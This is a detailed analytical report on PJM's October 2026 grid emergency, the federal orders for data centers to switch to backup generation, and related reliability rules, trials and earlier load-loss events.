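PJM had served a record load of about 168 GW on 2 July. In the week of 13 October, Souder wrote, only 66 percent of its generating capacity was available. That is about 121 GW, some 47 GW less than the July peak.

More than two-thirds of the missing capacity was out for planned maintenance or construction. Another 15 GW or so, about 8 percent of the fleet, was out unexpectedly, by PJM's preliminary count. On 31 August, before the maintenance season began, PJM had 15.5 GW of generation and transmission outages in total, or 8.5 percent of system capacity (PJM, 2026). The rate of failure in October therefore looks fairly ordinary, and the planned work accounts for the higher total.

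The table shows the same rough sum of demand and outages for other days, using actual peaks. Figures are in gigawatts, and the last row is PJM's forecast.

| Day | Peak demand | Out of service | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2025 | 110 | 56 | 166 |
| 1 September 2026 | 152.8 | 15.5 (31 August) | 168.3 |
| 17 September 2026 | 127.7 | 33.9 | 161.6 |
| 13–14 October 2026 | 108 | 61.6 | 169.6 |
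| 19 October 2026 | 94.6 | 72 | 166.6 |

Demand varies by 58 GW between these days, but the sum of demand and capacity out of service varies by no more than 8 GW. Owners take more plants offline for maintenance as demand falls in autumn, which uses up most of the capacity that mild weather frees. Spare capacity in October is therefore not much larger than in a September heatwave, and demand 8 GW above forecast can use up a good part of it.

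As the sun set on Tuesday, output from PJM's solar plants fell from 10.7 GW at 4 p.m. to almost nothing at 7 p.m., according to kilovar1959. Demand fell much less, so gas, coal and oil plants had to produce about 10 GW more. Batteries supplied less than 0.2 GW. A plant that goes from part load to full output to replace solar power can no longer serve as reserve, which is why the reserve price rose while total generation stayed level.

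**Transmission.** Some of the power could not reach where it was needed. Owners had scheduled outages on a 500-kilovolt line on the border of the Dominion and Pepco zones from 16 September to 17 November, and on a 765-kilovolt line farther west until 19 October, according to PJM's September outage list (PJM, 2026). Two more lines in Dominion's zone were due to go out on the morning of 12 October, according to the October list (PJM, 2026). PJM recalled transmission work where it could, so one or more of these lines may have been in service.

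The prices suggest that the lines limited where power could go. At 7:18 p.m. on Tuesday, electricity cost $474 per MWh more in Baltimore than across PJM as a whole. If cheaper power could have flowed freely into Baltimore, the two prices would have been close. In September, too, congested lines kept some plants from serving Washington, Maryland and Virginia. The fleetwide margin of 6.7 GW therefore overstates the power available to the most strained zones.

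**Exports.** In its application, PJM listed significant firm export obligations among the causes. Its expected net exports of 1.8 GW were twice the 900 MW margin, and the quick end to Tuesday's shortage prices is good evidence that exports mattered that evening. But PJM could not simply have kept the power. MISO's spokesperson said MISO was short too, because of warm weather, plant outages and weak wind. Power from MISO helped PJM a day later.

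### PJM's explanation and the Energy Department's

PJM spokesman Jeffrey Shields blamed long-term growth in demand, which was rising faster than companies could add generating capacity, and unpredictable weather, which was leaving less time for maintenance, according to The Express' *PJM Interconnection issues alerts warning of tight electricity supplies* (2026). Souder made the same argument but put more weight on data centers, whose electricity use hardly changes with the season.

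PJM has about 11 GW of data center load. That was 6.5 percent of the July peak but about 10 percent of the October peak, because air conditioning use falls in autumn while data center demand stays steady. This steady demand leaves less time for maintenance. The load is also far larger than the shortfall on the evening of Tuesday, 13 October, so without data centers there would very likely have been no emergency.

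It is harder to show that data center growth explains why October 2026 was worse than October 2025. Average demand from 1 to 8 October was 85.5 GW in 2026 and 85.9 GW a year earlier, as kilovar1959 pointed out. But the 2025 period includes 6 October, when demand reached 110 GW, so a warm spell that year could be hiding growth since then. Even so, demand on that day was higher than at any time in the 2026 emergency, and PJM issued no capacity alerts. PJM's (2025) summary of operations for that month lists four brief calls on synchronized reserve and a number of local warnings, but no general shortage.

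Outages account for more of the change. They were about 5.6 GW higher in the October 2026 emergency than on 6 October 2025. PJM's lowest projected margin was 6.7 GW this time, compared with 13.3 GW in October 2025, so the extra outages could explain most of the 6.6 GW difference. Dajewski called the original 70 GW of outages typical, but they were well above those on the tightest day of the previous October.

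PJM coordinates the outage schedule with the owners, so it could have allowed less work in the same week. But Dajewski said in the September review that the work has to happen at some point and PJM can't keep deferring it. The winter outlook supports this view, since PJM expects demand of up to 147.5 GW this winter, and about 46 GW of generation failed during Winter Storm Elliott in 2022. A plant that skips its October repairs may break down in January, when a blackout would be more dangerous. PJM and the owners did bring back about 10 GW before Tuesday, and the evening would have gone much worse without it.

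The weather turned a tight week into an emergency, mainly by raising demand above what PJM had expected while outages were already in place. Souder acknowledged that the temperatures were not extreme. PJM can apparently run close to its limits in October even without warm weather. It issued an advisory for 19 October with demand 13 GW below the previous week's peak, and gave maintenance and construction as the only reasons.

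The Energy Department gave two rather different explanations for the blackout risk. Potomac Local's *Energy Secretary warns of blackouts, issues emergency order for Mid-Atlantic grid* (2026) reports that the department's public warning blamed high demand, autumn generator maintenance and planned transmission outages. PJM gave largely the same reasons. Wright, in his own statement, blamed past leaders' energy policies, which he said had made the grid more vulnerable to blackouts "when the sun doesn't shine or the wind doesn't blow."

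Wright was right that the grid would be most strained just after sunset. Reserves ran short then, and the evening with more solar output to replace was the harder one. Capacity on PJM's grid grew by about 4 GW in eighteen months, but nearly all of the growth was solar, which supplies no power at seven o'clock on an October evening. Owners have retired roughly 15 GW of generation since 2022, according to The National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026). If those plants had stayed open and a third of their capacity had been out, as in the rest of the fleet, PJM would have had about 10 GW more available.

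But his explanation doesn't account for most of the missing generation. Sunset removed about 10 GW, on a schedule PJM knew to the minute. Outages removed 61 GW, from nuclear, coal, gas and hydro plants as well as wind and solar. The retirement figure also doesn't separate plants that closed because of federal policy from those that closed because they were old or losing money. And producing solar power in the afternoon did no harm in the evening, unless the solar farms had driven out plants that would otherwise have been available then.

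PJM's capacity purchases suggest that the long-term shortage is real but was still small in October. For the year that began in June 2026, PJM's planning reserves were 18.4 percent, 279 MW below the 18.6 percent target. The shortfalls are much larger in later years, at about 6.5 GW in the auction for the year from June 2027 and 6.8 GW in the one for the following year, as PJM (2026) reported in July. Slow construction, retirements and data centers all contribute to these later shortfalls. In October 2026, the immediate problem was that PJM had almost enough generating capacity, but a third of it was not running.

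### Errors in the news coverage

The order authorized PJM to direct data centers to backup power but did not require it to, and any data center that left the grid would have run on its own generators. Several reports nevertheless gave the impression that the government was about to cut data centers off. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, wrote that the order "prompted" PJM to direct data centers to backup power if necessary. The trade magazine tEDmag more accurately described the procedure as a step PJM takes only after it has exhausted its generation and demand response.

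PJM recalled its non-firm exports on Tuesday, when it was still several steps away from using backup generators. The Express wrongly reported that PJM could use backup generation before it had to curtail exports.

PJM can recall maintenance outages under its own rules, and it did so on Sunday, a day before Wright signed the order. *Why are 65 million Americans under a power grid emergency?*, an article on the video game site Attack of the Fanboy that relied on a Unilad report, wrongly listed the recall among the "drastic steps" that the order allowed. Its headline was also misleading, because the 65 million people were at the lowest of three alert levels and didn't have to do anything.

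About 15 GW of the roughly 62 GW offline was due to unplanned outages, but UA.News reported that owners had taken all of it offline for maintenance. UA.News also compared October's demand with a 2006 record that PJM had broken in July.

Some people suspected that Russian bots had written the more alarming posts to influence the midterm elections. Kilovar1959 thought the posters more likely wanted clicks, and agreed with one of the posts only that the situation was not normal.

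## How a data center stops drawing grid power: Northern Virginia 2024 and Phoenix 2025

PJM didn't order any data center off the grid in October 2026, so that week doesn't show how well an ordered switch to backup power would have gone. Most of the evidence comes from accidents. Data centers in Northern Virginia have several times taken gigawatts of demand off the grid without being asked, and the largest of these events came less than three months before the October order.

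### From the grid connection to the generators

A large data center takes high-voltage power from its utility, lowers the voltage with transformers, and sends power to the servers through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS). If grid power fails, these units keep the servers running until the generators start. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025 after a large disturbance, describes several UPS designs. A centralized UPS has a bank of batteries and typically supplies 2 to 5 megawatts. Some data centers instead put battery units of 3 or 4 kilowatts in the server racks. A rotary UPS uses a flywheel instead of batteries and has a clutch that connects the flywheel to a diesel engine.

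When the grid fails at a data center with a centralized UPS, the equipment works roughly in this order:

1. An electronic switch moves the servers onto batteries in a fraction of a cycle, which is less than a sixtieth of a second.
2. If the voltage doesn't recover within a few seconds, the controls send a start signal to the generators. A diesel engine needs about ten seconds to get up to speed. A group of them takes longer, because the engines have to fall into step with one another before they can share the load.
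3. A transfer switch disconnects the building from the utility and connects it to the generators.
4. The UPS starts recharging its batteries, and the chillers that cool the building restart.

The transfer switch keeps the generators apart from the grid because a generator that feeds current into a broken line can endanger a repair crew that believes the line is dead. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation to PJM's members, included Dominion's finding that one data center had fed current back into a broken line.

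An ordered switch is easier on the equipment than a sudden one. With 15 minutes' notice, the operator can start the engines, let them warm up and check them before leaving the grid. The batteries then have to cover only the moment of transfer. If an engine won't start, the operator finds out while the building still has grid power.

Some backup generators will fail because starter batteries die, old fuel clogs filters, or transfer switches stick. A small data center might have 25 generators and the largest close to 200, according to Energy Connects' *US Eyes Diesel Generators to Meet Growing AI Power Demand*. If each had a 99 percent chance of starting, all 25 would start about 78 percent of the time, but all 200 would start only 13 percent of the time. Operators therefore buy spares. A fault that affects every generator at once, such as one in the shared controls, is worse.

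Cooling can fail even when the power supply works. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a room packed with AI servers can overheat within minutes. Pumps and fans may run from a UPS, but large chillers usually stay off until the generators take over, and then need several minutes to reach full output again.

Many data centers store enough diesel for a day or two. The hypothetical 60 MW center in Virginia would burn about 4,200 gallons an hour, or about 200,000 gallons over two days. That supply is ample for an evening like those in October, but in a week-long winter emergency the center would compete for fuel trucks with every other site in the region. Gas engines supplied by pipeline don't need a tank, but they can run only while the pipeline delivers gas.

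How a data center returns to grid power depends on its equipment. After a brief dip, a battery UPS usually switches back by itself as soon as the voltage recovers, while a rotary UPS typically has to be switched back by hand. After a long run on generators, an operator would normally return the building's load to the grid in blocks, then let the engines idle for a few minutes to cool.

### What a switch means for AI training and online services

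If everything works, the servers have power throughout and their users notice nothing. The operator worries about the small chance that a room of servers loses power.

A large AI training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips working in sync, so losing one room of them can stop the whole run. The operator then restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. If the run saves a checkpoint every hour, a failure loses an average of half an hour of work across all of its chips, plus the time to restart. With 15 minutes' warning, the operator can save a checkpoint just before the switch to backup power and lose very little.

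A chatbot or a payment system can't pause like that. Its operator protects it by running copies at several sites and sending users' requests elsewhere when one site fails. This works well for a fault in one building but less well under an emergency order, because PJM may move every data center in a zone onto generators at the same time, including those meant to take the extra traffic.

### The disturbance of 10 July 2024

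Just after 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Dominion's zone. The failure caused a permanent short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, as intended.

Automatic controls then tried to reconnect the line three times at each end. Utilities set lines up this way because most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as those caused by lightning or a falling branch. This fault persisted, so the line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a fifteenth of a second. In the area that lost load, the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

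About 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid, and NERC found that all of it came from data centers. The data centers' own controls had switched them to backup power, and utility equipment had not disconnected any of the demand.

Most of the loss came at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, when about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at once and stayed off the grid for hours. NERC traced this to a setting that counts dips. When the controls count a set number, typically three within a minute, they transfer the data center to backup power and leave it there until someone reconnects it manually.

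Both settings are reasonable on their own, since a utility should try to restore a line that may have been hit by a branch, and a data center has reason to stop relying on a supply that has failed three times in a minute. But nobody had coordinated them, so an ordinary reclosing sequence was enough to take a gigawatt of demand off the grid. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who works on data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, calls this lack of coordination the oldest failure in protection engineering. The failure affected so many sites at once because companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus.

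Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7 percent above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which hold the voltage up when demand is high. NERC concluded that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a level that threatened the grid. It was concerned that grid operators had not expected the loss of load and that the next one could be bigger.

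The next one, on 17 February 2025, was about the same size, but the one on 22 July 2026 was two and a half times as big. At 7:56 that morning, a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line in Dominion's zone, apparently because someone had tightened the bolts incorrectly. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW moved to backup power. This drop in demand raised the voltage, and 67 seconds later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of load to leave the grid. Demand across PJM fell by about 3,800 MW, a little less than the sum of the two losses, perhaps because some load had already returned.

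Frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and within half a minute PJM's exports jumped from 2.1 to 5.3 GW as the surplus flowed into neighboring grids. PJM's dispatchers brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned to grid power within 30 minutes. The line had already tried to reconnect several times when the first big loss of load occurred, so the counting settings may have contributed again. PJM and Dominion have so far attributed the event only in general terms to how data centers respond to voltage dips.

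### Why a sudden loss of demand is dangerous

Engineers have long planned for the sudden loss of a big power plant, but traditionally not for the sudden loss of the same amount of demand. When that demand disappears, generators produce more power than customers use, so they speed up, and their controls have to cut output within seconds. Plants already running at their minimum can't cut any further. If the frequency or voltage rises far enough, plants disconnect to protect themselves, which can leave the grid short of power.

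Frequency still had plenty of room to rise safely in July 2026. If it rose in the same proportion to lost demand, losing 7 GW at once would push it to about 60.17 hertz. This is a crude extrapolation, but the result is well below the 61.2 hertz up to which PJM now proposes that data centers run normally. Voltage is the more immediate danger. It rises most where demand has dropped, which is also where the other data centers are, and the second wave of lost demand in July showed how one loss can cause another.

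PJM reported in August that the event had no significant effect on reliability. In November, while asking FERC for new rules, it described the same event as a serious threat. The two accounts are compatible if PJM was referring in November to what a larger event could do rather than to the damage this one did, though its request also gave it a reason to stress the danger.

The grid can more easily handle data centers being ordered onto backup power on an evening when supply is tight. It needs less demand then, and most power plants are running at high output, so they have plenty of room to cut back. Voltage could still rise too high, because capacitor banks, which raise voltage, are likely to be in service when demand is high.

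Dominion's data centers draw roughly 7 GW, which the utility puts at 27 percent of its previous record peak. If PJM called on all of them and they left the grid at an even rate over 15 minutes, demand would fall by about 470 MW a minute. The loss of solar power at sunset on 13 October averaged about 60 MW a minute. But the 15-minute deadline doesn't require an even rate. If most operators use the time to warm up their engines and then switch in the last two minutes, the drop in demand will closely resemble the one in July.

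PJM and the utilities would do better to switch data centers to backup power in groups of a few hundred megawatts, with enough time between groups to correct the voltage. In July, Dominion connected the first of its reactors, which lower the voltage, about two and a half minutes after the first loss. That suggests gaps of a few minutes. If PJM needed several gigawatts, those gaps would be hard to fit into 15 minutes, so it would have to call some groups earlier than others.

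In a January 2026 letter, *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies* (Department of Energy, 2026), the Energy Secretary asked grid operators to work out an order of priority with the sites. The stated reason was to balance help for the grid against the sites' essential functions, not to control the voltage.

NERC warned after the 2024 disturbance that how fast large loads such as data centers reconnect to the grid matters as much as how fast power plants start. PJM plans to develop its own limits on reconnection speed in early 2027, so it had no such standard in place for the October emergency.

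### The reliability rules since 2024

For almost two years, the response to the Virginia disturbance was mostly voluntary. NERC set up a task force in August 2024, published a paper on the risks in July 2025 and sent the industry an alert that September. In May 2026 it issued a level 3 alert, the highest it issues. NERC had reviewed 33,282 MW of operating data center load and found that grid models couldn't predict how 77 percent of it would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*.

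On 16 July 2026, six days before the record event, FERC ordered NERC to propose by the end of the year mandatory standards for "computational loads," meaning data centers and cryptocurrency mines. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reported that the order also opened the way to holding the sites' owners directly accountable under federal reliability law, as power plant owners already are.

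NERC's first standards passed their final industry ballot in October, Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. They would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. An earlier draft set thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kilovolts, which would have covered many smaller operators. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

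These first standards mainly cover connection requirements and data for grid models. They don't specify which voltage dips a data center must tolerate without leaving the grid, an ability engineers call ride-through. NERC expects to add ride-through requirements in 2027.

On 16 November, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve ride-through rules that would take effect on 16 January 2027. New data centers of 50 MW or more would have to show that they comply before they connect, and existing ones would generally get a year to do so.

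*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), a draft presented in September, lets a data center use its batteries during a deep voltage dip but requires it to return to at least 90 percent of its earlier grid demand within two seconds after the voltage recovers. Cooling equipment may disconnect if the voltage falls below 35 percent of normal. In 2024 the voltage fell below that level in places, so some of the cooling load could still have disconnected under these rules.

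Other grid operators have set or proposed similar limits. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, also allows two seconds. Its rule took effect in August 2026 but exempts many sites that were operating or had signed agreements by November 2025. MISO's draft allows one second. According to Utility Dive, operators in Ireland recorded four losses of data center demand between 2022 and 2025, the largest 387 MW, and a proposed rule there would allow half a second.

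Two utilities in PJM already had their own rules. Dominion requires large electronic loads to stay connected through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which closely matches the July 2024 event. American Electric Power requires them to stay connected through at least two consecutive voltage disturbances. A data center set to disconnect at the third dip would meet American Electric Power's minimum but violate Dominion's rule.

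PJM's one-year deadline may be the hardest part for existing sites. Savalia, who supports the idea of ride-through, wrote in POWER Magazine that some changes need only new settings, while others need a redesign that takes years. He thinks some existing equipment can't provide ride-through. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, has asked NERC to account for the equipment's limits and not to single out one industry.

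The rules concern data centers that stop drawing grid power without being asked, so PJM could still order data centers to switch to backup power.

### The Phoenix trial and its successor

A data center can also give the grid some relief while staying connected, by having its computers do less. In May 2025, Emerald AI tested its software for doing this in Phoenix, Arizona, with Oracle, Nvidia and a local utility, Salt River Project. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Emerald AI, reported the results in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*.

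The trial used a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips in a commercial Oracle data center. The team labeled each job by how much delay its user could accept. Jobs in the strictest group, such as answering users in real time, could not be slowed at all. Jobs in the other groups could be slowed by an average of up to 10, 25 or 50 percent over three to six hours.

The software could save power by lowering the chips' power limit, which makes them run more slowly, by pausing a job after saving a checkpoint, or by moving a job onto fewer chips. The team had measured beforehand how each job's speed depended on power, and a simulator used those measurements to choose the mix of methods.

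On 1 and 3 May, the utilities required the cluster to cut its power by 25 percent at peak demand and hold the cut for three hours. The cluster had to reduce its power gradually over 15 minutes and return just as gradually, without overshooting its earlier level. It met these conditions on both days. In another test, based on a California emergency in August 2020, the software cut power by 15 percent and then by a further 10. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than its label allowed.

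That last result depends partly on how the jobs were labeled. In one of the four mixtures of work, jobs that couldn't slow down occupied 14 of the 32 machines. If all the machines drew similar power, the other 18 had to use about 44 percent less to cut the total by 25 percent. This was possible because most of the jobs on those 18 machines were training runs allowed to lose up to half their speed. A data center that mostly answers users' questions could cut its power use much less, unless it could send the work elsewhere.

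The trial was also small. At 400 watts each, 256 chips draw about 100 kilowatts, so the cut was at most about 25 kilowatts, about the average use of 20 American homes. The team measured only the chips' power, not that of the cooling or the rest of the building. It also knew the jobs in advance, which public cloud operators often don't.

A later trial tested somewhat more, but at a scale not much larger. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a 130-kilowatt cluster that made both rapid and sustained cuts while protecting priority jobs. The team also shifted work between clusters in different places according to the strain on each local grid, which addresses the Phoenix method's weakness with jobs that can't wait. The hypothetical 60 MW center in Virginia is still more than 450 times as large as this cluster. The method probably scales because it works job by job, but a 25 percent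 cut from a real site of that size can't be relied on until someone has tried it.

Even partial success would be useful to PJM. Cutting a third of its data center load by 25 percent would save about 900 MW, equal to the cushion it forecast for 14 October. The 15-minute ramp in Phoenix also matches PJM's time limit for backup generation, and the cut needs no diesel.

Colangelo and colleagues cite studies suggesting that the country could connect up to 100 GW of new data centers without extensive new plants and lines if those data centers could cut their power use by about a quarter for up to 200 hours a year. That is 2.3 percent of the year, not "far less than 1 percent" as they write. PJM has needed fewer hours than that so far. Souder counted nine days in 2026, through mid-October, on which PJM used demand response, which would total 27 hours at three hours a day.

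The October order couldn't have required data centers to slow their computers, because it covered only the operation of backup generation. A data center would have to offer that reduction in power use voluntarily, for example through demand response.

### Where the 35 GW figure comes from

The Energy Department's figure of 35 GW is at least ten months older than the October order. In a speech to a gas industry forum in Washington on 2 December 2025, Wright said that running the generators for a few hours a year would expand the grid's capacity by that amount, and complained that emissions rules stood in the way.

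Wright didn't explain where the 35 GW figure came from. *Wright floats backup generators as grid fix* (Dabbs, 2025) reports that the department did not respond to a request for the underlying data. Argus Media also noted that Wright had given no details of the generators he was counting. His January letter to grid operators mentioned only "tens of gigawatts" and cited no source. Bloomberg Government's *US Calls on Data Centers to Prepare Backup Power Ahead of Storm* (2026) reports that he repeated the 35 GW figure in a statement the same day.

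By May, the figure had become an official estimate. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026) stated that more than 35 GW "remains available nationwide." The Department's *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026) repeated the sentence in July, and the October release gave the same number. The figure stayed the same even though "remains" suggests a running count and companies were building data centers and installing generators throughout that time.

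35 GW is a believable rough total for the engines in the country, and may be low. The operating data centers in NERC's review drew about 33 GW. If most of them have enough generators to carry their whole load, plus spares, they could account for 35 GW without including any generators at factories or hospitals.

Treating the total as new supply for the grid is misleading because most backup generators can't send power out of the building, as Bloomberg Government pointed out in January. Many more are at exempt sites, and the department has never said publicly whether its figure includes them.

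### How much relief PJM could get

A generator that can't feed the grid can help only by replacing the power its own site would have drawn. The 60 MW data center in Virginia has 72 MW of generators, but switching to them frees up only 60 MW. If the center were drawing 45 MW, switching would free up 45 MW. Estimates of how much power backup generators could free up should therefore start from PJM's data center load, about 11 GW, rather than generator capacity.

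PJM says about 10 GW of this is at sites of 50 MW or more. PJM would have trouble calling all the smaller sites within 15 minutes.

Exempt sites come off the total, and so do data centers in demand response, whose cuts PJM would already have used. Some of the remaining sites would fail to switch, or would switch too late. As a formula:

relief = load × (1 − exempt share) × (1 − share in demand response) × share that switches in time

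No public figures seem to exist for any of the three shares, so the table uses guesses to show how much each share matters.

| Case | Load (GW) | Exempt | In demand response | Switches in time | Relief (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 30% | 20% | 70% | 3.9 |
| Middle | 10 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 7.3 |
| Generous | 11 | 5% | 5% | 95% | 9.4 |

Even the cautious case gives more than four times the 900 MW cushion forecast for 14 October. The middle case is about a fifth of the department's national figure. Factories and other large customers with generators would add to these totals, but PJM hasn't published their load or backup capacity.

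The accidents are a check on these guesses. In July 2026, data centers took about 3.8 GW off PJM's grid in less than two minutes without warning, so the cautious case is well within what the equipment can do. But those data centers returned to grid power within half an hour. The longest large transfer so far was in July 2024, when about 1.26 GW stayed on backup power for hours. An evening shortage could require several gigawatts to stay off the grid for two or three hours, which PJM's data centers haven't yet shown they can do together.

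Much of the relief would come where PJM needed it, because Dominion's zone has more than 60 percent of PJM's data center load and was one of the three zones where PJM expected the worst strain in October. Power freed up in Northern Virginia could also help nearby Washington and Baltimore, as far as the lines between them allowed. But having so many data centers close together would make the voltage harder to control during the switch to backup power, and most of the exhaust would be in one part of Virginia. If all the engines burned diesel, they would use about 1.5 million gallons in three hours of the middle case.

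## January and February 2026: the first backup power orders, in Texas, the Mid-Atlantic, the Carolinas and Florida

The idea of using customers' generators to support the grid entered federal policy in July 2025 in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which was mainly about helping American companies build AI but also dealt with the electricity they would need. According to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01*, the first of the backup orders, the plan recommended drawing on existing backup power at times of peak demand. It also recommended looking for new ways for large customers to manage their consumption when the grid is under strain, which is closer to what Emerald AI had tried in Phoenix two months earlier.

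Wright pursued the first recommendation. In December, he complained about the 35 GW of idle generators and dismissed the pollution rules that limit their use, saying, "Emissions rules or whatever … people, come on" (Wittenberg, *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, 2026). He had a reason to act seven weeks later, when a winter storm hit.

### The letter of 22 January

Winter Storm Fern began on Friday 23 January. The day before, Wright wrote to the country's grid operators inviting them to request emergency orders, "even merely by phone call", according to the Department of Energy's copy of the letter. The Department's regulations require much more from applicants. The operators applied with short letters.

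Wright promised to review the facts of each request. If he agreed there was an emergency, he would let the operator direct backup generators to run as a last resort before EEA 3.

He also wrote that it would be inappropriate to make places such as hospitals and military bases run their generators "early in an emergency". That wording left open the possibility of requiring it later, but the January orders exempted such sites altogether.

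The Department already had a draft order when Wright sent the letter, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026). ERCOT and PJM both began their requests by saying they were responding to him. The Department had thus chosen the remedy before any operator applied, whereas an operator normally asks Washington for help after running short of power.

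### Texas

ERCOT applied for an emergency order on Saturday 24 January. Its *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026) forecast demand of about 84,000 MW for Monday morning, above the winter record of 80,560 MW. ERCOT asked for authority over customers that the Department would identify as having backup generators.

Wright signed the order at 7:34 p.m. Eastern time that day. It covered data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites in general, without listing customers, and had the same exemptions that the July order for PJM later used. Wright amended it the next day, and it expired at the end of 27 January. Before using the amended order, ERCOT would have had to deploy everything it buys in its markets, except the services that respond to changes in frequency. ERCOT (2026) explained that it planned to contact the affected sites itself.

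The order allowed ERCOT to act before or during EEA 3, and PJM's order two days later used the same trigger. This allowed PJM to act at a somewhat earlier stage, because it can declare EEA 3 while every customer still has power. ERCOT's request described EEA 3 as the point at which it would have to cut off customers, so in Texas "before EEA 3" meant just before blackouts.

ERCOT seems never to have come close to needing the generators. On Sunday afternoon its dashboard showed normal conditions and sufficient reserves, according to FOX 4's *Texas winter storm* (2026). More than 83,000 Texans had no electricity at the time, but ERCOT thought these were probably local outages, and switching data centers to diesel doesn't restore power to homes whose own lines are down.

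About a million customers lost power during Winter Storm Fern, but they "didn't lose power because generation failed", according to a statement quoted in GovCIO's *DOE Strengthened Grid, Cyber Defenses During Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

There is no sign that ERCOT called on any backup generator. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026) reports backup power running only in Florida. The department wrote this fact sheet to promote the orders, so it would probably have mentioned a call by ERCOT.

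### PJM and the missing list of generators

PJM first sought relief for its power plants. It reported outages rising toward 20 GW, and Wright signed a power plant order at 1:25 a.m. on Sunday 25 January, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-2* (2026).

On Monday, PJM asked for the backup order as well. Bryson forecast a peak of about 147,000 MW for Tuesday morning and several straight days above 140,000 MW, while fuel supplies were also under stress. Wright signed the order at 6:58 p.m. that day. It was due to expire on 31 January, but the Department later extended it to 2 February.

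Bryson had asked for authority over data centers "specifically identified by the Department". Like ERCOT, PJM apparently expected the Department to know where the generators were, which was reasonable because Wright had announced four days earlier that the Department had "identified" more than 35 GW of them. On Thursday, three days after the order, PJM's spokesman Jeffrey Shields told Utility Dive, "We are still working out who has backup generation". PJM also didn't know how quickly the sites could switch or how they were connected.

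Analysts at Capstone, a research firm, doubted that the order would achieve much and called the policy "a political tactic to appear more prepared". Using federal data, they counted only about 9 GW of backup generation nationwide, some of it already in demand response. The count may be too low, because the federal survey of generators generally leaves out smaller units. The analysts also argued that grid operators had no way to dispatch the generators and no new payment to offer the owners.

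The order made running the generators mandatory, and PJM stressed this to the data centers, although the analysts had suggested it would be optional. The analysts were right that there was no dispatch system. PJM had to write its procedure during the cold spell and did not send it to its members and data centers until the Thursday.

PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) set up the chain of calls that PJM's manual still uses. The transmission owners asked that all communication go through the account representatives who already dealt with each large customer. That made sense for planning but looks less suitable for an emergency, unless the representatives could be reached at any hour.

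A data center might also have had very little warning. PJM told operators that once it called on demand response, EEA 2 and EEA 3 could follow quickly, and encouraged them to watch for alerts on its website and phone app. In the notice, PJM set no deadline for the switch and asked only that everyone act as quickly as they safely could. It added the 15-minute limit later.

In January, PJM planned to declare EEA 3 once the utilities told it that they had tried to reach the data centers. Under the June version of its manual, PJM declares EEA 3 when it makes the call. The change presumably means that PJM doesn't have to wait for phone calls to finish while its reserves run down.

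The notice left several practical matters open:

- **Exemptions.** PJM called the question of whether a site served a critical need "fact-specific", and advised data centers to discuss the order with their utilities. It did not name anyone who would make the final decision.
- **Refusals.** The notice didn't explain what a utility could do if a data center stayed on the grid. In its May request, PJM (2026) asked for express permission for utilities to disconnect data centers.
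- **Fuel.** PJM expected very high demand for longer than many data centers' diesel would last, but the notice had no guidance on refueling.

It did cover the return to grid power, which a data center would have to coordinate with the transmission owner. By 11 a.m. the next day, utilities would also have to send PJM a list of the generators they had called on.

Data center companies said little publicly in response, probably because none of them had to do anything. Bisnow, which covers commercial property, overstated the order's effect when it reported that data centers could run their generators without being limited by rules on emissions, noise or any other normal constraint. The order still required operators to monitor and record their emissions as far as feasible, and it didn't excuse them from emission fees.

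PJM wrote in the notice that it did not expect to use the procedure, and it never did. On Thursday it was still assessing whether to enter or stay in EEA 1. Its winter record of 143,700 MW still stood, so Tuesday's demand must have been at least 3 GW below the forecast.

### The Carolinas

Duke Energy, whose two utilities serve much of North and South Carolina, was under more strain. By the time it applied for an emergency order on 26 January, it had reduced demand by more than 700 MW and secured about 2,200 MW of extra supply, according to its *Request for Emergency Order Pursuant to Section 202(c)* (2026). Its usual emergency measures include public appeals, cuts in power use by large customers and a 5 percent voltage reduction. PJM reduces voltage only after it has called on the data centers.

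Duke's request was milder than PJM's. It wanted "non-essential" customers with generators to be allowed to run them past their pollution limits during EEA 2 or EEA 3. The Department instead authorized Duke to direct data centers and other large customers to run their generators, but only as a last resort before EEA 3 or during it.

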